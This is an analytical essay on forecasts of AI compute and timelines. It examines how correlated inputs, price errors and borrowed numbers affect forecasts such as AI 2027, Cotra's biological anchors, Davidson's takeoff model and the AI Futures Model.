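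The share that the study assumed one developer could obtain now looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 11% of the 15 million delivered. If OpenAI put 80% of that into one run, as the study assumed, the run would get about 9% of the world's supply, just below the 10–40% range. Lowering the share would reduce both the power and chip limits, offsetting some of the faster growth in each.

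The share of installed capacity that the largest training run will need depends on how fast training compute and capacity grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. It projects that training compute will grow four- to fivefold a year and capacity 2.3-fold. At that rate of capacity growth, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and runs get 15% longer each year, the largest run of 2030 would need about 36% of all capacity. If capacity instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, the run would need 6%.

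According to the same report, developers could overcome a data shortage by training on images and video and by using compute to generate new material for reasoning training. If that works, data no longer limits training as long as compute is available, and the data limit depends on the chip limit.

Construction plans are roughly consistent with the 2030 date. The largest site in Epoch AI's list of planned data centres is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. Hyperion could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months under the study's assumptions about speed and utilization. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time would need 16 million H100e. If the single-site record kept doubling every seven months after Hyperion, one site would reach that size in spring 2029.

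The training run forecast for 2030 would use about 400 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI.

### Money as a slack input

The four limits leave out money, which may not constrain the leading developers for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind chips and data centres for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the investment. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term.

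By contrast, The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Its article introduces a discussion with executives of three specialist cloud companies (Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda). Money may well be tighter for such companies than for Anthropic, whose suppliers guaranteed much of its debt. Most of the chip debt that Broadcom backed pays 5.75% interest, while investors demanded 8.5% on a smaller, unbacked part that ranks lower for repayment.

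Even the largest companies have less financial slack than before. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Under the Anthropic deal, lenders also release the chip loan in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so a late delivery delays the money too. In a minimum model, the late chips and late money together lower the forecast no more than the missing chips would on their own. A forecaster who drew the chip and money limits independently would treat what is mostly one risk as two separate ones.

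### Lead times

The limits also depend on how early someone decides to raise them. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated lead times, from the plan for a project to its use, at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
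| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. This creates a feedback loop if investors raise spending in steps and wait to see the returns on each step before funding the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

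A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Suppose each 2.2-fold step takes a year plus the lead time added by the larger scale. Five steps bring the stock to about $770 billion, and the added lead times are roughly 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 years, which total about five years. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI says lead time increases by eight months for each tenfold increase in scale, and that four months is plausible. Those values would cut the total delay to 3.4 and 1.7 years, respectively.

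A test that varies only the growth rate and holds lead times at today's level would leave out this feedback, so modeled compute would grow as easily at $500 billion as at $15 billion.

Evidence since then suggests that the feedback is weaker or slower than Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, and xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year by November 2026 and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth that the lead-time analysis started from. But Epoch AI also reports that growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. That slowdown could also reflect the end of the surge that followed ChatGPT.

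Lead times also limit which changes a sensitivity test can sensibly include. The 2024 study estimated that new gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but new transmission lines take about ten. A forecaster looking one year ahead can treat factories and power lines as fixed, and should mainly vary how developers divide the chips they have. For a forecast of 2030 made at the end of 2026, doubling chip output through new factories would require companies to commit the money almost immediately.

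## The AI 2027 compute forecast and forecasts built on it

At least two later forecasts take numbers from the compute forecast in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in April 2025. Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

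Dean splits that growth into chip efficiency, which grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, and chip production, which grows by a factor of 1.65. Efficiency is processing performance per unit of chip area, and production is total chip area, so a chip twice the size of an H100 counts as two.

The forecast sets chip production at the lowest of three limits, which come from the supply of processor wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Wafers were plentiful, since AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most relevant lines in 2023, and production was limited by packaging and memory. Dean assumed that capacity for both would double every year, faster than the 1.6-fold growth suppliers were predicting, and then divided that by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Both limits therefore grow at the same rate, and raising either one alone would leave the forecast unchanged.

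The largest developers also get a rising share of the stock. The leading company (Dean uses OpenAI as the example) goes from 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% three years later, so its compute grows 3.4-fold a year.

### Labels instead of ranges

The published text of the AI 2027 compute forecast gives single numbers without probability intervals and does not test its inputs, either one at a time or together. Instead, it labels four of its five sections "uncertain but informed" and the fifth, on how a company divides its chips among training, research and customers, a best guess.

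A simple version of the model shows what varying the inputs one at a time and together would have revealed. It starts with 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and adds three years of production. Production was 5 million H100e in 2024 and grows 2.23-fold a year (1.35 × 1.65). The total at the end of 2027 is 100 million H100e, the same as the published forecast. The low and high values in the table are invented.

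| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in production | Stock at end of 2027 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 1.25 or 1.45 | 1.65 | 84 or 118 |
| 1.35 | 1.4 or 1.9 | 70 or 139 |
| 1.25 or 1.45 | 1.4 or 1.9, both low or both high | 59 or 165 |
| 1.45 or 1.25 | 1.4 or 1.9, one high and one low | 81 or 116 |

Which of the last two rows is more realistic depends on why the inputs vary. Dean's deduction for manufacturing difficulty implies that faster efficiency gains slow production, which would narrow the range. An investment boom could speed up both efficiency gains and production, and so widen the range.

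### The forecast against data for 2025

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. It also estimated that this stock had tripled during 2025, growing by 2.7 times as much as it had in 2024. The other estimates for earlier dates in the next table follow from those three numbers. The developers' figures come from Epoch AI's September estimates.

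| | AI 2027 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million |
| Added in 2024 | 5 million | 4.9 million |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Leading company (OpenAI), end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |
| xAI, end of 2025 | 1.5 million | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) |

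Dean's forecast for the compute stock at the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, partly because two errors offset each other. His starting stock was 27% above the later estimate, but he forecast 2.1-fold growth for 2025 instead of threefold.

The apparent error in the starting stock may come from incomplete data. The two sources agree almost exactly on 2024 production, so the gap comes from chips sold earlier, which Epoch AI's data cover less well. According to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, the data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for other makers. If the count lacks 2 million H100e of older chips, the stock at the end of 2024 would have been 8.7 million, close to Dean's figure, and would have grown 2.5-fold in 2025, still faster than forecast.

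The faster growth came from production, efficiency or both. If efficiency improved 1.35-fold, as Dean expected, chip area must have doubled in 2025 to give 2.7 times as many H100e. This is plausible because TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold that year. In that case, Dean was about right on raw capacity but wrong to deduct for manufacturing difficulty.

How much compute counts as "available" also depends on how long chips take to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The forecast of 18 million was too high by either estimate.

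Errors in the developers' shares tend to offset each other because the shares can't add up to more than 100%. Dean expected xAI to spend around $30 billion on servers in 2025 and to keep all its chips for itself. xAI ended the year with less than half the compute he projected, and in 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. A forecaster who draws each company's share independently would miss that when one company's share falls, another's can rise.

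The spending forecast for 2026 looks too low. Dean projected $600 billion on AI data centres, while Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion. The forecast stock of 40 million H100e may be more accurate. Epoch AI's rough estimate of two- to threefold growth would give 40 to 60 million by the end of the year. The stock grows less than the higher spending would suggest, partly because chip prices have also risen.

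*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, reports that quarterly sales have recently grown at a rate of 2.5-fold a year. If yearly sales keep growing at that rate instead, the stock will pass 100 million around the end of August 2027, four months early.

### The training run that did not happen on schedule

Dean multiplied the world stock by the leading company's share and by the fraction of its compute used for training, and projected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. The project was very unsure, but its best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier.

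The stock of compute and OpenAI's share of it were close to the forecast, so the error most likely came from the 40% of compute that Dean assigned to training. Two assumptions made that share too high. He expected OpenAI to use 30% of its 2025 compute to serve customers, but Epoch AI estimates that serving took about half. He also assigned more than half of the remaining compute to training runs, whereas Denain and Wu found that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took about a tenth of its research and development spending in 2024.

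If that tenth still held in 2025, final runs got about 5% of OpenAI's compute, an eighth of Dean's 40%. Using 5% would shrink the forecast run to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4. The comparison is rough, because Dean's figure also covers runs that never led to a release. Still, this input came from the only section he had labelled a best guess.

Fast AI progress since then does not show that the compute forecast was right, because a scenario can predict the pace of progress correctly even if it gets the size of training runs wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean (2026), calculated in November that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

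### A lower forecast for 2030

The AI Futures Project has reportedly since lowered its long-range compute forecast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, reports that the group's 2025 estimate was 435 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2030. An earlier draft gives the group's newer figure as 300 gigawatts, from a scenario that was unpublished at the time.

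The cut of about 30% in the 2030 forecast, from 435 to 300 gigawatts, understates how much the expected growth changed. AI 2027 had projected 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but Europe 2031 puts capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Growing from 15 to 435 gigawatts in five years requires a 1.96-fold increase each year, while growing from 30 to 300 requires 1.58-fold. Keeping the old growth rate and correcting only the starting point would have given about 870 gigawatts in 2030. Most of the difference in starting capacity comes from power per chip. The AI 2027 figures imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, while OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts works out to 1.1.

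Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It assumes there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031. If they were used only for AI chips, they could in theory produce enough for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts.

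The draft's own forecast for 2031 is 373 gigawatts. It comes from extending the AI Futures Project's forecast by one year with a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The EUV calculation is a useful check that the result is physically possible, but it is weak evidence that the result is right, because the share of machines making AI chips is a guess.

The regional figures have a more independent basis. Europe 2031 counts known and announced European data centres to get almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, or 5.6% of the world total. If the world total reached 500 gigawatts and Europe built only what it has announced, its share would be 4.2%.

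### Why agreement between forecasts can mislead

Kumar and Manning gave AI 2027 most of the weight in their growth rate for total compute. If the growth rates in AI 2027, Kumar and Manning, and Europe 2031 are similar, that is partly because the other two draw on AI 2027.

Suppose two forecasts start from the same source. The error in the logarithm of each is s + e, where s is the error inherited from the source and e is the forecast's own error. If s has a standard deviation of 0.3, each e has a standard deviation of 0.2, and all these errors are independent, then each forecast's log error has a variance of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The correlation between the two log errors is 0.09 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.7.

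Averaging the two halves the variance of their own errors but leaves the shared part alone:

variance of the average = 0.09 + 0.04 ÷ 2 = 0.11

The standard deviation falls from 0.36 for one forecast to 0.33 for the average. Averaging two fully independent forecasts of the same quality would bring it to 0.25. Adding more forecasts from the same source would never bring it below 0.3.

A forecast can also borrow a number and use it for a different quantity. Kumar and Manning used the 3.4-fold growth in AI 2027 as an estimate for total AI compute, but in AI 2027 that is the growth of the leading company's compute, and the world's stock grows 2.25-fold. The borrowed number has happened to fit better so far, since Emberson found that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But using it this way removes the link between compute growth and the leader's share. Part of the 3.4 comes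 from that share rising, and in Kumar and Manning's forecast a more dominant leader would mean fewer AI models.

The data used to judge these forecasts are not fully independent of them either. Dean took the 1.35-fold efficiency trend from Epoch AI, compared his estimates of company holdings with Epoch AI's ranges, and later gave feedback on Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute. The overlap is probably small, because the 2025 estimates depend mostly on sales and disclosures from after the forecast, but it would tend to make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

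The same problem arises within a single track record. Seven of the AI Futures Project's fifteen numerical predictions for 2025 concerned compute. Averaging all fifteen individually gives a pace of AI progress that is 75% of the predicted pace, while averaging by category gives 58–66%. The group preferred averaging by category because it considers compute less central to the pace of progress. Another reason to average by category is that seven predictions built on the same few inputs are likely to succeed or fail together.

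### When an error in price becomes an error in the count

Chip counts have a built-in dependence of their own. Epoch AI derives those for Nvidia and AMD from revenue and price, so an error in the price causes an opposite error in the count. It attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200:

| Assumed average price | Chips sold | Price × chips |
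|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 5.0 million | $126 billion |
| $30,000 | 4.2 million | $126 billion |
| $35,000 | 3.6 million | $126 billion |

The estimate began with a single revenue figure. A simulation that drew chip price and chip count independently could pair $25,000 with 3.6 million chips or $35,000 with 5.0 million, so revenue would range from $90 billion to $176 billion.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a bug had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 too high and its chip counts too low. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above the number that Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total returned almost to its previous value. The adjustment makes the estimate more accurate, but Nvidia's disclosure is no longer an independent test of it.

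Dividing revenue incorrectly between chip generations also leads a model to overcount one generation and undercount the other. Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, against Nvidia's 3 million, and 4.3 million Hoppers, against Nvidia's 4 million. The model's total number of chips is only 2% too low. But a Blackwell does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the model's total computing capacity is 7% too low, at 10.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) instead of 11.5 million. The effect was larger for Google's chips. When Epoch AI revised its view of how quickly Google had moved to newer models, its estimate of the number of chips rose 5% and its estimate of their computing capacity rose 36%.

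Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of levels if the percentage error in price is the same every year. Prices that are 10% too high in every year make every count 9% too low but don't affect the growth rate. If only the 2025 price is 10% too high, yearly sales that appear to have grown 2.7-fold actually grew almost threefold.

The same error can also enter a forecast twice. Suppose a forecaster estimates today's stock of chips from revenue data, then adds the chips that future budgets will buy, using the same price estimate for both. If that price is 10% too high, both figures are about 9% too low, and so is their total.

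## Long-range AI forecasts that depend on compute

Some researchers go beyond forecasting chips and training runs to estimate when AI will be able to do most human work. Compute is only one of several inputs to these estimates, and nobody can yet measure some of the others, such as how much training an AI of that kind would need.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known early forecast of this kind in 2020. It estimates when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020. The estimate rests on comparisons with biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, and it spans many orders of magnitude. Cotra then projected how much developers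 could supply:

effective compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures improvements in training methods. If a new method reaches the same result with half the FLOP, effective compute doubles. The probability for a given year is the share of the estimates of required compute that the supply of effective compute would cover. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability was 46% by 2050, and Cotra gave 2050 as the median date.

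In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast to 2040. The revised hardware figures included three corrections that each raised FLOP per dollar. The newest chip was two to three times as fast as the one in the original forecast, large companies paid a third to a half of the listed rental price, and utilization had risen from a third to about a half. Multiplied together, the corrections raise the starting value of FLOP per dollar 6- to 14-fold.

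### Substituting the superforecasters' inputs

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 people answered questions about existential risks. They included 80 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some questions covered quantities similar to the inputs in Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left the training requirement unchanged. This moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090.

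That shift is the net effect of changing several inputs at once. The next table shows roughly how each change affects the effective compute of the largest run in 2050. The calculation assumes constant growth rates, except that Cotra's spending growth slows to 3% a year once spending reaches about $200 billion.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Effect of the change by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years | $35 million in 2024, doubling every 8.4 years | 800 times less |
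| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024, doubling every 4.1 years | 68 times less |
| Algorithmic efficiency | doubling every 2 to 3.5 years | doubling every 1.6 years | 9 to 360 times more |

Together, the three changes make the largest run 150 to 6,300 times smaller. The algorithmic change partly offsets the other two and would have brought the date forward on its own. Hadshar attributes most of the delay to slower growth in spending and in FLOP per dollar, with slower spending growth the largest single cause.

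Hadshar also moved all the inputs together to the ends of their 90% intervals. The most favourable set gave a median of about 2065, and the least favourable gave a date after 2100. Even the most favourable set gave a 32% probability by 2050, below Cotra's 46%.

The substituted answers measured slightly different things from Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters predicted retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts. Their algorithmic forecast covered only image recognition up to 2030, where progress may be easier than for AI in general. When asked directly, they put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, far below the roughly 35% that the model gave with their inputs. Most of their disagreement with Cotra was therefore about the training requirement or the model itself, which the substitution did not change.

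### The input that was most wrong

By 2023, the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters predicted for the end of 2024. GPT-4.5 cost roughly $390 million, which was 11 times their forecast for 2024 and about 40% of Cotra's forecast for 2025.

Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimated in December 2022 that the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9- to 37-fold. Even at 1.9-fold, the compute needed would halve about once a year. Over five years, Cotra's rates give a 3- to 6-fold improvement, while halving every nine months gives a 100-fold improvement.

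Cotra called the hardware price forecast the least robust of the inputs and spent very little time on algorithmic progress. There was little evidence on algorithmic progress in 2020, and Cotra assumed it would be slower towards transformative AI than researchers had measured on narrow tasks. The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra on algorithmic progress but much less accurate on spending, so their combined forecast was later than Cotra's.

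Some critics doubt that one bad input explains the late date in Cotra's forecast. They suspect that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input to keep the answer reasonable. This is hard to prove or disprove. If forecasters do work this way, the errors in their inputs are correlated even when the real quantities are not.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to 100%. He treats this time as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all the tasks and the amount needed for 20% of them. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude,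 with a plausible range of 1 to 8. The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows, which increases as AI takes over more of the research on chips and software.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents two tests of the model: a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 samples and what Epoch AI describes as a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. According to the code's documentation, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the sensitivity analysis moves each input between a conservative and an aggressive value, keeps the rest at their best guesses, and ranks the inputs by the change in takeoff length. From the results, Davidson lists these inputs as most important, in order:

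1. The training requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The gap between that requirement and the one for 20% of tasks.
3. How much research speeds up when the effort doubles.
4. How much software improves for a given amount of research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.

The top two inputs, the compute needed to automate all tasks and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% of tasks, cannot vary independently. If full automation took relatively little compute and the gap were large, the requirement for 20% of tasks would be so low that AI would already be doing them. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* sets the distance from 1% of tasks to 20%, in orders of magnitude of compute, at half the distance from 20% to 100%. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If full automation takes 10³⁶ effective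 FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude more, the gap can be at most about 7.7 orders before the model implies that AI could already do 1% of tasks. If full automation takes only 10³⁰, the limit is about 3.7 orders.

The simulation rejects any draw in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. It then redraws every input except the training requirement, because Cotra's distribution already accounted for this evidence. The redrawing lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens the median takeoff from about 5 years, the result with best-guess inputs, to about 4. Accounting for AI research being easier to automate than other work shortens it further, to about 3 years. Setting every input to its central value therefore gives a considerably longer takeoff than the simulation's median.

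### Correlated draws in the simulation

Davidson did not draw the inputs independently. The code applies adjustable rank correlations, which link the order of the draws rather than their sizes, between groups of inputs. The most important are:

- a strong correlation between the growth rates of spending in different areas of AI, such as chip research and software research;
- a medium correlation between the training requirement and the gap;
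- a medium correlation between a low training requirement and fast growth in investment, which is easier from a lower starting level.

All three tend to widen the results. For example, suppose three growth rates add together and are equally uncertain. Their sum has a standard deviation 1.7 times that of one rate if they are independent, and 2.8 times if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Davidson thinks he probably set the correlations too high, which makes extreme takeoffs too common. On the other hand, his sampling never goes beyond the conservative and aggressive values, which makes extremes too rare. (The code's documentation instead treats those values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would leave room for draws outside them.)

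A simple calculation suggests that a link between gap and speed could widen the range of takeoff lengths. Suppose the 90% interval for the gap is 1 to 8 orders of magnitude, and the 90% interval for speed extends a factor of three either way. If the two are independent, the top of the 80% interval for takeoff length is 11 times the bottom. If their logarithms have a correlation of −0.5, so that large gaps tend to go with slow progress, the ratio is 18. Davidson's simulation gives 0.8 to 12.5 years, a ratio of 16. Part of the link in his model comes from its structure rather than the correlations. When full automation takes less compute, the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips as takeoff begins, so developers can speed up by raising that share.

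Davidson also reran the simulation with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The median year of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. In a test like this, rank correlation does not shift the other inputs, because lowering the whole distribution leaves the order of its draws unchanged. A forecaster who thinks a lower requirement would also mean faster investment has to change the investment range as well.

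The model also has strong interactions. The full report gives takeoff lengths with and without the effect of AI automation on progress:

| Scenario | With automation (years) | Without (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium timeline, aggressive inputs | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
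| Medium timeline, conservative inputs | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

Testing automation only at the best-guess inputs would show that it speeds up a medium-timeline takeoff by a factor of 2.8, but that factor ranges from 1.7 to 4.5 across the scenarios.

One of Davidson's conclusions comes from varying one input while holding the others fixed. He finds that if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner. A larger gap between the requirements for partial and full automation then means a lower requirement for partial automation, so AI starts to speed up research earlier. In reality, whatever made the last tasks hard to automate might also make early AI less useful to researchers, and full automation could then come later.

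### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model. One of its main outputs is when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. The model bases this date on time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the AI can complete with a given reliability. The model extrapolates the time horizon and accounts for compute growth and for AI speeding up its own development.

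The input with the largest reported effect on the forecast date of an automated coder is whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last. Changing it can move that date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The date is also very sensitive to the current doubling time and to the time horizon an automated coder would need.

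An invented example shows why the factor matters so much. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes as long as the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 6 doublings | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| Same length | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 10% longer | 3.9 years | 10.7 years |

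The factor's range is narrow, but its effect compounds like that of a growth rate, so it matters more when AI needs a longer horizon. Between the top and bottom rows, the time grows 1.6-fold if AI needs 6 more doublings and threefold if it needs 12. The factor also interacts with the current doubling time. With one set of the project's inputs, making every doubling equally hard delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models gave 2030.

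METR considers this sensitivity excessive. Its own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Fewer inputs make a model easier to check but do not remove the uncertainty. An input that the modeller leaves out or fixes at one value has no bar in a tornado chart, so the forecast can look more certain than it is.

In its simulations, the AI Futures Project specified correlations between the inputs for how quickly AI improves at coding and those for how quickly it improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Partly as a result, early automation and a fast takeoff tend to occur together. The feedback from better research taste is at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Some inputs also affect progress both before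 and after coding is automated, so independent draws would probably have weakened the link without removing it.

One of the model's builders was unsure that the link should run in this direction. If automation comes late, the world will have far more compute by then, which could make the takeoff faster.

Compute explains part of the difference between the old and new models' forecasts. At median inputs, the predicted date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about one year of this delay to slower projected growth in the leading developer's compute and staff, about one year to including the compute that experiments need, about two years to a smaller effect of AI on research, and the rest to other input changes.

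### When slower compute growth also slows algorithms

Cotra's formula treats algorithmic efficiency as separate from compute, but researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that use compute. If compute grows more slowly, algorithms may improve more slowly too, and a test that varies compute alone would miss that effect.

Whitfill and colleagues model this dependence with two equations. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of algorithms:

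Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. The second describes the rate of algorithmic progress. λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, this ratio settles down once A^β grows as fast as E^λ. From then on:

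growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Let γ be the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. The growth of the time horizon is γ × (growth of C + growth of A). If training and experiments each keep a constant share of all research and development (R&D) compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, so:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

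The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. If R&D compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's historical figure of seven months. The next table shows what happens if compute growth then falls to twofold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth of R&D compute | Algorithms | Time horizon doubles every | Time for 6 doublings |
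|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | improve at the usual rate | 6.8 months | 3.4 years |
| Twofold a year | keep improving at the old rate | 9.1 months | 4.6 years |
| Twofold a year | slow down with compute | 13.6 months | 6.8 years |

Varying training compute alone gives a delay of 1.2 years. Including the effect on algorithms gives 3.4 years.

The dependence between compute and algorithmic growth also affects the width of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster is unsure how fast compute will grow, and algorithmic growth is always 0.95 times as fast. Drawing the two growth rates independently, without changing either one's range, would make the standard deviation of their sum about 30% too small.

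The link between compute growth and algorithmic progress also makes some combinations of inputs implausible. The superforecasters expected slow growth in spending and FLOP per dollar but fast algorithmic progress. At a ratio of 0.95, their compute growth would support a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 2.9 years, rather than the 1.6 years they forecast. Cotra's faster compute growth would support a doubling every 1.3 years, rather than her 2 to 3.5 years, so her forecast would have the faster algorithmic progress of the two. The ratio is an estimate for one company in recent years, so this is only a rough check, but the compute and algorithm inputs don't fit together well in either forecast.

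Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, the slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and delays 80% reliability by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

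### How far the proportional rule can be trusted

The evidence for a constant γ comes from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rises roughly linearly with training compute, and a single slope for all 30 data points explains 91% of the variation within groups. Correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data raises this to 95%. But the line flattens slightly at the high end, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. When they allowed returns to diminish, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

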